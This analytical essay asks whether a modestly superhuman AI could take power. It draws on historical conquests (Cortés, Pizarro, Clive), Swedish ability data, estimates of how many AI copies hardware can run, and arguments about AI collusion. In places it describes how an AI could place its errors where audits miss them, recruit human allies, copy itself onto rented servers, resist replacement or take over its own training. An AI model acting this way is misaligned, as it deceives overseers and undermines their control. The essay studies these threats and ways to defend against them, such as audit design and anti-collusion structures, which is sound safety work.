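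A person working with an AI can score lower than the AI alone without having lost power to it. In Goh's diagnosis trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about 14 points lower than GPT-4 alone because they were free to ignore it. The loss still matters because it gives a hospital that wants the best results a reason to take the final say away from its doctors. The hospital could keep control with a smaller loss of accuracy by using the kind of limits and audits that banks use on their traders, such as checking a sample of the outcomes.

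The experiments are less reassuring about an AI with aims of its own. The systems they tested were meant to help, and their mistakes were accidental. An AI that wanted to mislead people could put its errors where they were least likely to look. The people judging hotel reviews got only 55 percent right on their own, hardly better than guessing, so they would have had little chance of spotting false answers chosen to fool them. A hospital's checks on outcomes would work better if the AI couldn't tell which cases the hospital was going to check, because it then couldn't keep its errors out of those cases.

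## The historical record of intelligence, capital and allies as sources of power

Nobody in those experiments was trying to take power from anyone else, but history has many contests between groups that differed in knowledge, wealth and weapons. Everyone involved was human, so these contests can't show what a mind above the human level would do, but they show what people needed besides intelligence to gain power over others.

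### Clever people in unfamiliar places

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call such cases the "lost European explorer experiment". Their main example is Sir John Franklin, who set out in 1845 to find a sea route along the north coast of America. Franklin had two ships, a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and every man died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The local name for the main harbour means "lots of fat", and the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years.

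Living on the island took skills that newcomers were unlikely to invent in time. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found its breathing hole under the snow and felt out the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler, then laid a bit of down over the opening and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Warm clothes required the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness. Franklin's men had the same brains as the Netsilik and about two years to work such things out, but they failed. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik and survived. In the Maclean's interview *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*, Henrich says Franklin's men died because Franklin, unlike Amundsen, refused to consult the Inuit.

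The comparison is somewhat unfair to Franklin, who had more than a hundred men to feed, while Amundsen's party numbered seven. The Netsilik lived in small groups, and the island might not have fed a hundred more people even if Franklin's men had known how to hunt.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence because they were living in their own homeland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered all three but couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and the population grew again.

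Henrich thinks something similar happened more slowly in Tasmania, where rising seas cut people off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. In his 2004 model, a society can lose technology without anyone becoming less intelligent. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, so in a large group someone may surpass the person they copied. Average skill then changes in each generation by:

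Δ = β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

If α is six times β, a skill survives in a group of about 230 learners or more. If α is nine times β, the group needs about 4,550. A skill that is 50% harder to copy therefore needs about 20 times as many learners.

The evidence that this happened in Tasmania is weak. According to a review of the archaeology cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians did stop making simple bone tools, but they made canoes, clothes and stone tools, which are more complex. In an experiment described in the same paper, people made paper planes after seeing earlier ones. The planes flew further over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because people couldn't remember so many designs.

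Other tests of the link between population and technology have had mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes another survey by Collard, in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the link. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts complex tools better than population density does. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested Henrich's model under less convenient assumptions about how people learn and found that it largely held up. So the mechanism is plausible, though Tasmania may not be an example of it.

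The cases of the stranded explorers and the Polar Inuit are evidence against the idea that intelligence alone brings power. But an AI system is less helpless than Franklin, because it learns from far more written material than he had. It may still lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Grace gives the example of a factory owner, who benefits from the intellectual work of the people who built the factory, though even the owner may not have that knowledge in explicit form. Unwritten knowledge gives people some protection against a modestly superhuman AI. But Amundsen learned what he needed in two winters, so the protection probably won't last long if people are willing to teach the AI.

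### What a hundred thousand people built

Even with the right knowledge, a large project needs labour and equipment. Grace illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, which involved 100,000 people. She argues that anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match such a project by itself is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". She thinks a few people may have kept the project from needing twice as much labour, but that they were mostly the ones running it.

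Most of the 100,000 people who worked on the bomb built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, so the figure overstates how much thinking the project required. An AI that did the work of every physicist would have saved a few thousand salaries and perhaps some time, but people would still have had to build the plants. In this kind of work, whoever owns the factories and pays the workers can hold back an AI even if it knows exactly what to do.

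Grace allows an exception for tasks that depend on the few most capable people. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10. Adding 100,000 ordinary mathematicians may not help, so the first AI to solve a problem of difficulty 10 could surpass all of humanity at that task while being only slightly better than the best person. Finding a hidden flaw in widely used software could be such a task, and an AI could do it without a factory.

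### Intelligence and success in Sweden

People within a single society share the same technology, so differences in their success might show more directly how much intelligence helps. Sweden has unusually good data on this because for decades its army tested nearly every young man. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later jobs. Most took the tests at 18, before university could affect the results, and they had reason to try because a good score led to a better military posting.

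The cognitive test covers problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical skills. The army scores it from 1 to 9, where 5 is average and each point is half a standard deviation. Psychologists also interviewed everyone who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score for traits such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability. The third column below shows Barak and Edelman's conversion of the cognitive scores.

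| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 676,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640,000 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530,000 |

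If scores follow a bell curve, the average chief executive of a large firm scored higher than about 80 percent of men, and the average doctor scored higher than about 88 percent. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman conclude that societies and firms don't pick their leaders for having the greatest intellect.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, reached a similar result with data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on a combined measure of cognitive ability, personality and height. But more than 100 times as many men in management had a better combination and never ran a large company during the seven-year study. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

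Intelligence did improve a man's chances of running a large company. Adams and colleagues report that 17 percent of large-company heads came from the top 4 percent in cognitive ability, so men in that group were about four times as likely as the average man to reach such a job. Grace cites estimates that an American with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than one with an average IQ. These advantages are useful but far smaller than the advantage humans have over chimpanzees.

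The averages for each job also depend on how people get into it. Swedish medical schools admit students largely on grades and test results, so doctors are almost bound to have high scores, while company boards look for experience. Many bright people may also not want to run a company. Knüpfer suggests in Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* that they may not think the pressure and uncertainty are worth the money. A man who could have run a large firm but chose surgery raises the doctors' average, and the table doesn't separate him from a doctor who tried business and failed.

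A more serious limit is the narrow range of the test. Everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average gets a 9. That is about one man in 25, and the test can't distinguish most of them from someone whose ability is one in a million. Even at the high end of ordinary ability, researchers disagree about the pattern. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reports that among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability stopped rising above earnings of about €60,000 a year, and was slightly lower in the top 1 percent than just below it. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports instead that the relationship gets steeper near the top. Because researchers don't agree on the slope within the human range, nobody can extend it to an AI beyond that range.

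Grace answers that the human range isn't narrow, and chess ratings support this. But the Swedish men faced limits that don't matter in chess. Each had one body and one career, so he couldn't run ten companies at once however clever he was. The law also kept a brilliant surgeon from seizing someone else's company. The data are good evidence that a modest advantage in intelligence brings modest success to a person who follows the rules. Conquests are better evidence about people who broke the rules.

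### Three conquests

In the early 1500s, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese defeated or dominated much richer states. In his 2020 post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo uses three of these cases to argue that an AI could take over the world without godlike technology or a large share of its resources. He says in the post that he is not a historian.

| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
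|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| Europeans | about 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents' weapons | no steel, horses or guns | no steel, horses or guns | guns, sometimes more cannons than the Portuguese |
| Disease | smallpox during the war | an epidemic when he arrived | played no part |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | some Inca generals, then a puppet ruler | several local rulers |
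| Result | fall of the Aztec empire | gradual control of the Inca empire | control of important ports |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés defeated that force and recruited the survivors. An uprising then drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses, and they returned the next year with a huge local army.

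Pizarro invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. For months, Pizarro gave orders to the empire through its own ruler, whom he later murdered. Afonso aimed to control trade by taking strategic ports instead of whole empires.

### Weapons, disease and experience

Kokotajlo considers European weapons necessary but not decisive. Early guns took a couple of minutes to reload, and many Spaniards in Mexico swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and thorough training would have conquered Mexico. He may understate the gap in weapons in the Americas, though, since nobody there had faced cavalry or a steel sword. In the Indian Ocean the gap was much smaller, apart from the quality of Portuguese ships and some of their guns.

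The usual objection to Kokotajlo's account is disease. The political scientist J. C. Sharman considers it more decisive than military superiority in the Americas, according to a review of his book *Empires of the Weak* in StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after the Spaniards had seized the emperor and fled the city, and that it also killed the Spaniards' allies. Even if disease cut a state's strength by 90 percent, he argues, a force that could beat a state 10,000 times its size with that help could still beat one 1,000 times its size without it.

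That calculation assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. An army that loses most of its officers in a month may lose a much larger share of its strength than of its soldiers, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. Kokotajlo makes a stronger point when he says that disease helped the Spaniards mainly by causing chaos they could exploit. The Inca empire was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic when Pizarro arrived, so his success is weak evidence of how a stable state would have fared.

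Kokotajlo also credits the conquerors' strategic and diplomatic skill, which he attributes to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. The peoples they attacked had no such experience with strangers from overseas. An AI would have no experience of conquest either, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect.

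The conquests support the chimpanzee argument least on intelligence, because the conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had knowledge that others had gathered, much as the Netsilik knew how to hunt seals and Franklin did not. Thirteen years after Cortés seized the Aztec ruler, Pizarro used the same trick on the Inca, who had apparently never heard of it. An AI can read every account of these conquests, but so can the governments and companies it might try to deceive.

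### Allies and divisions

Kokotajlo says Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán had. Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered 1,000 to 1 needs soldiers a million times as effective as their opponents to beat them all at once, and no armour or tactics could provide that. The Spaniards never had to win at those odds, because in the final assault they made up only about 1 percent of their own side, which consisted mostly of people who resented Aztec rule.

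In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process. A would-be ruler wins one fight, gains allies from it and uses them in the next, so the starting force can be small. But he credits the Spaniards with most of the initiative. A commenter on the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, says that the local peoples were hostile to one another and sought allies themselves. The Tlaxcalans, long-standing enemies of the Aztecs, may have seen Cortés as a useful recruit for their own war.

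Sharman generalises this in *Myths of military revolution*, which argues that European expeditions overseas did not use the tactics and large armies that had changed warfare in Europe. Sharman attributes early expansion to local support and, above all, to the Europeans' deference to powerful states. On this view, Afonso could hold ports partly because he did not try to conquer the empires behind them. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) present the opposing theory that a military and naval advantage often made expansion possible and profitable. But they identify only one European asset that worked everywhere, the artillery fortress, which let newcomers defend what they had taken.

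Europeans also failed more often than Kokotajlo's examples suggest. Portugal and Spain's Habsburg rulers committed huge numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa and gained little, according to Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak*, and in 1698 the Omanis captured Mombasa despite its European-style fortifications. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo acknowledges that perhaps a dozen expeditions wandered around the Americas and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. His cases show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large state, but not that it usually does.

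The successful conquerors gained power by taking control of people and institutions that already existed, which the Manhattan Project comparison leaves out. One person can't build what 100,000 people build, but may be able to give them orders. Pizarro had no roads, storehouses or tax officials in Peru until he captured the Inca emperor, whom the officials obeyed. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers against roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside. Eight years later the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

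Wealth and institutions thus protect people well against an outsider who acts alone, but much less well against one who can turn some of those people against the rest. A modestly superhuman AI that nobody helps has to get all its chips and labor from people who can refuse. If it wins over a general, a board or a government, it gains the resources they control, even if it is no more persuasive than Clive.

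None of these conquests involved a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital. The Inca ruler Manco Inca escaped Spanish control, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. The Tlaxcalans negotiated better treatment after the war than other peoples received, although the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies. People who could resist, bargain and understand their enemy still lost their independence, so people could lose to a modestly superhuman AI in the same way.

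They would have a better chance if they had warning and time to act on it. In the 1850s Japan faced Western fleets that its forces couldn't match. Its leaders knew that Britain had defeated China, and within a few decades they had bought and copied the technology they lacked. Japan went through a civil war in the process, but no foreign power conquered it.

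## AI's advantages in speed, copying and shared learning

Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 Europeans and needed tens of thousands of local warriors to take the Aztec capital. An AI could instead add to its own side by copying itself onto more computers. Early humans had no such advantage over other apes. Being software also gives an AI other advantages.

### What software can do that early humans could not

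Early humans thought with neurons much like those of chimpanzees, so they did not think dramatically faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future model that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The gap is widest in reading. A person needs about 25 minutes to read 6,000 words. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives an idealised calculation in which a rack of 72 chips spends about a thousandth of a second on a text of that length. Models write more slowly than they read because they produce tokens one after another. Epoch assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, about four times the pace of human thought.

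Raising and educating a person takes around twenty years, while copying a trained model takes minutes. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, fills about 500 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can transfer in 40 seconds. The new copy is as skilled as the original from the start. However, each copy needs chips to run on, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

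Copies can also share what they learn. When a chimpanzee learns to crack nuts, the others have to watch and practise. A developer can collect records from a million copies, train one model on them and replace every copy with the improved version. A million copies gather about 2,700 years of experience in a day, though much of it is repetitive. For now, most of this sharing happens only at the next training run or through written notes.

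Developers can also modify an AI system directly. They can train in a new skill, test the new version against the old one, and go back if the new one does worse. Nobody can do this with a person, and evolution changes a species only from one generation to the next. But this advantage belongs to whoever controls the training. As long as developers control it, retraining is one of the main ways people can correct an AI. They would lose that ability if an AI gained control of its own training.

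Finally, each copy starts with what the original learned from the written record in training, so the copies a developer adds are already trained specialists, unlike the newborns who add to a human population.

### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that the computers used to train an AI could then run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more computing than running. He assumed an AI that could do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. He used figures of 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

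Those inputs described a hypothetical system of about 2036. The same method works with figures closer to today's. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a run of that size lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then:

- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 7.8 million ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 6.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token ≈ 160 million tokens a second
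- 160 million ÷ 10 tokens a second per worker ≈ 16 million workers

The compute per token fits a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time, with two operations for each. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion. Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than human thought, which Epoch assumes runs at 380 words a minute.

The training run may be smaller than this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a company statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, though the largest may have taken more. A run of that size would lower the estimate from 16 million workers to about 3 million. But a large developer has many more chips than one training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power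 equal to 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If all of that computing power ran copies at the efficiency Epoch assumes for OpenAI's existing service, it could support about 100 million workers.

A model's token may also accomplish less than the equivalent amount of human thought. Epoch found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full working day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, compared with 240,000 at the human pace of thought. The hardware in the example produces about 14 trillion tokens a day, enough to do the daily work of 1.7 to 17 million people.

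### Why memory lowers the number

The calculation so far treats arithmetic as the only limit. To produce each token, a chip must also read the model's weights from memory, along with a *KV cache*, which holds intermediate results for all the text the model is working with. Many users can share one reading of the weights, but each has a separate cache that grows with the length of the text. Beyond a certain length, chips spend more time reading the caches than the weights. Singh (2026) works this out for several chips in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*.

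*VeriCache* (2026) gives an example with a 32-billion-parameter model on a single H100. The model's weights take up 64 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving 16. A request with 2,000 tokens of text needs about 0.3 gigabytes of cache, so the chip can handle about 50 such requests at once. A request with 100,000 tokens needs about 15 gigabytes, so the chip can handle only one at a time. A provider can't get round this limit by grouping more users together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that in models with a traditional design, the total cache grows in proportion to the size of the group.

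An agent that works on a project for days needs a lot of text in view, including its instructions, the files it is changing and what it has already tried. Long inputs reduce how much output chips can produce. Epoch estimated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the estimate fell fortyfold to 500 million. Some of that drop comes from processing the longer inputs, which an agent can partly avoid by keeping its cache between steps, though this ties up memory.

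The last column below applies the whole fortyfold drop, so it is a rough and fairly pessimistic figure for agents on long jobs.

| Hardware | Tokens a second | Workers, short texts | Workers, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days | 32 million | 3.2 million | 80,000 |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days | 160 million | 16 million | 400,000 |
| All of OpenAI's computing, end of 2025 | 1 billion | 100 million | 2.6 million |

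Epoch estimated that the chips OpenAI used to serve customers in late 2025 could do the work of 7 million people, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to 300 million. This applies only to tasks that AI can already do. The figures are very uncertain, but even the low ones are comparable to the workforce of a very big company.

Chips' combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), so the memory limit has been easing. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

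### Two very long proofs

Millions of workers are only useful if they can work together, and the best-documented evidence of this comes from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected it to take years to rewrite the proof so that the program Lean could check every step. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

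The agents' first attempts failed. They made some progress, then lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Its central idea, according to DAPLab (2026), is a single tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent could see which ones still needed a proof. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which part to finish next.

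In November Anthropic tried again with 1,000 agents on a newer model, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that this team finished in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The task was easier this time because Anthropic supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first project.

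The second team was about nine times faster. It needed a third as many tokens, about 2 billion instead of 6 billion, and produced them only about three times as quickly, even though it had perhaps twenty times as many agents. Much of the improvement came from needing fewer tokens, thanks to a better model, the supplied lemmas or both.

Axiom Math, an AI company, took on a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work revealed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, along with many small errors. People were more involved than in the Fermat project. *The Classification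 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors and describes a blueprint that the agents received at the start.

At 240,000 tokens a working day, 6 billion tokens is roughly 100 years of human thought. Both teams were translating arguments that people had already found. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Formalisation also suits large teams unusually well, because it splits into thousands of pieces and Lean rejects any piece that is wrong. A team planning a company's strategy would have neither benefit.

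### What more copies can't speed up

Faster thinking doesn't shorten physical experiments. If a drug project needs 10 days of thinking and 90 days of growing cells, a team that thinks a hundred times faster finishes in just over 90 days instead of 100. More copies of an AI could design more experiments to run at the same time, but each experiment would need laboratory space, materials and a person or machine to carry it out.

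Some thinking also has to happen in order, because one step depends on the result of another. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the effect. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of:

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If 5 percent of a job must be done in sequence, 1,000 copies of an AI finish it 19.6 times faster than one copy would, and a million copies finish it 20 times faster. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that constraints of this kind could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI takes over AI research. Running each copy faster would shorten the sequential work, which adding copies can't do. Developers can, to some extent, run fewer copies at a higher speed on the same chips.

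Amdahl's law leaves out the work of keeping every agent informed. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and 1,000 agents form almost 500,000, which is why the Fermat team relied on a leader and a shared database. Larger teams also have more ordinary computing problems. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Nobody knows how well the 16 million agents in the example would work together, since even OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team had only 10,000.

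Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate something, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *ρ*. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging those of this many independent advisers:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers, and another million add almost nothing. Kokotajlo gave a similar number in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, though he was talking about values. He said that if a few companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds decide nearly everything. A developer can make the copies' errors less alike by giving them different information or having a different model check their work. Without such measures, an opponent who finds a flaw like the one in KataGo can use it against every copy at once.

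### Whether numbers could replace superiority

Karnofsky thinks the AI copies could defeat humanity through numbers alone if they wanted to and worked together. They could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip. People might try to switch them off, but he expects the copies to recruit human allies who would rent property and servers for them. He also thinks limiting the number of copies wouldn't remove the danger, since one escaped AI could break into or rent servers and copy itself.

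His argument relies on a large advantage in quantity, so it doesn't need the chimpanzee argument's premise that a slight edge in intelligence brings overwhelming power. It also answers part of Grace's point about the Manhattan Project's 100,000 workers, since even the long-text figure for a large training run is 400,000 copies. But those copies would still need someone to build the plants. Epoch AI points out in a study of robot production that software spreads almost instantly, while factory workers have to make each robot from physical components.

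Greater numbers alone don't usually create a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. India has about 150 times as many people as Switzerland, but the Swiss can still defend themselves, make treaties and follow Indian politics. If each AI copy is only about as able as a talented person, people can understand any one of its plans. But the hardware in the example writes 160 million tokens a second, and just reading all of that would take about 90 million people working full-time. People could have other AI systems summarise the output, as long as they trusted those systems.

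Having many copies could also let AI remove people's ability to resist and bargain, but probably only after the copies had robots and power stations that didn't depend on people. That could take a while, or growth could bring it about quickly. If the 2.6 million long-text workers in the table multiplied 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch estimates the world's capacity to run models is growing, they would outnumber the world's 5 billion people of working age in a little over six years. If they were well coordinated and each somewhat better than the best human, a population that large might surpass humanity as a whole, and so no longer count as modestly superhuman, even though no single copy had improved.

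People can also run copies of AI systems, an option early humans' rivals did not have. Anthropic's researchers used three consumer subscriptions to formalise a theorem about sums of three prime numbers in three days. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so much of the rest could run other people's systems. A side with fewer copies may not be far behind. If 5 percent of a job must be done in sequence, 10,000 copies finish it only about 2 percent sooner than 1,000 do, but the larger side gains much more in work that can be split almost completely into independent parts, such as searching millions of programs for security flaws.

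But Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies and governments is no protection if their AI systems coordinate against people.

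## Whether AI systems would act as one bloc or take sides with human groups

In both Karnofsky's warning and the chimpanzee argument, every AI system is on one side and every person is on the other. But humans never acted as one side against chimpanzees. They fought each other throughout their history, and chimpanzees lost their forests to whichever group wanted the land. Chimpanzees couldn't ally with one human group against another, but people might be able to ally with some AI systems against others.

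### Why AI systems might combine

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin's essay, AI safety researcher Lukas Finnveden gives a reason to expect AI systems to act as one bloc. If several AI systems are far smarter than people and none shares human goals, all of them can gain by overthrowing humanity and dividing what people own, even if they want different things. For example, if people hold 90 percent of the world's resources and two AIs hold 5 percent each, the AIs could take everything and split it evenly, leaving each with ten times as much as before.

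Demski adds that AI systems are likely to resemble each other. Even if there were hundreds of leading companies instead of three to five, they would all use similar training methods and data, so a fault in one company's AI would probably turn up in the others. Text written by one model can also end up in another's training data and make the second behave like the first. However, similar training doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two AIs that have both learned to want sole control would be rivals.

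Copies of the same model are the most likely allies, since each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. But copies work for different customers, and a bank may use one copy to stop a fraud that a criminal is running with another.

AI systems might also share a grievance, because companies often replace their models and any AI that wanted to go on existing would face that threat. An AI that expected to be replaced soon would also have a reason to act before it lost the chance. Legal rights might weaken this motive, but they would also give AI systems a lawful way to gather resources.

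### Why they might not

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to dividing the world into AIs and humans. In a January 2024 reply to Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he extends an argument of Hanson's by comparing AI systems to clever people. Clever people could in principle join forces and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group, and their interests differ. Barnett expects future struggles for power to divide the world along lines other than AI versus human. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because clever people have friends and relatives among everyone else, and an AI may have no such ties.

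Barnett notes that a well-known takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the name "Alex" both for one copy of a model and for all the copies together, which assumes that the copies would act as one, as the story requires. He also sees no strong reason why an AI trained to catch deception would stop doing so just because the deceiver was another AI.

A plot also needs members, and anyone the plotters approach might expose them. If each AI independently has a 1 percent chance of telling people, a plot with 100 members stays secret about 37 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 members almost never does. But identical copies don't decide independently. If a million copies all reason alike, their chance of keeping the secret could be close to a single member's 99 percent. If the copies came from ten distinct AI systems that decide independently, the chance would be about 90 percent.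 The variety of AI systems in a plot therefore affects its secrecy much more than their number does.

One reader replied that Barnett was assuming many reliably aligned AIs. Without them, AI systems might never form a natural coalition, yet the outcome could look much the same to people as if they had. History offers some support for this. In 1884 and 1885, rival European powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African land, and no African ruler took part. But rivalry among stronger parties helps a weaker one that can trade with them. Ethiopia bought weapons from several of those powers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

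### Designing against collusion

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers can decide how easily AI systems could collude. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, lists conditions that help or hinder them:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Systems the plot needs | few | many |
| Effect of one defector | the others can carry on | the plot fails |
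| Histories and aims | similar | different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | any system can reach any other | information flows through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | repeated, with visible actions | made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of these conditions | shared | not shared |

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler describes how an organisation could use AI systems it doesn't trust to carry out a large project. Competing models propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other models that compete to find faults. Specialised agents then carry out the steps within a budget while separate systems check their work. No single AI runs the project, and one honest critic may be enough to expose a bad plan.

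Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to build systems this way, because varied proposals and critics improve the answers. Recent agent teams follow this design less closely. The 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem all used one model, shared a database and worked together for more than a day, all of which make collusion easier. Developers can meet Drexler's conditions, but restricting what agents tell each other may slow the work somewhat.

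A common objection is that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. Each might work out which of the others would return a favour and act on that without exchanging messages. This would require them to predict one another extremely well, and a modestly superhuman AI might not be much better at this than people, who often misjudge whether a stranger will keep a secret. Drexler's scheme is therefore more promising against modestly superhuman systems than against the superintelligent ones he proposed it for.

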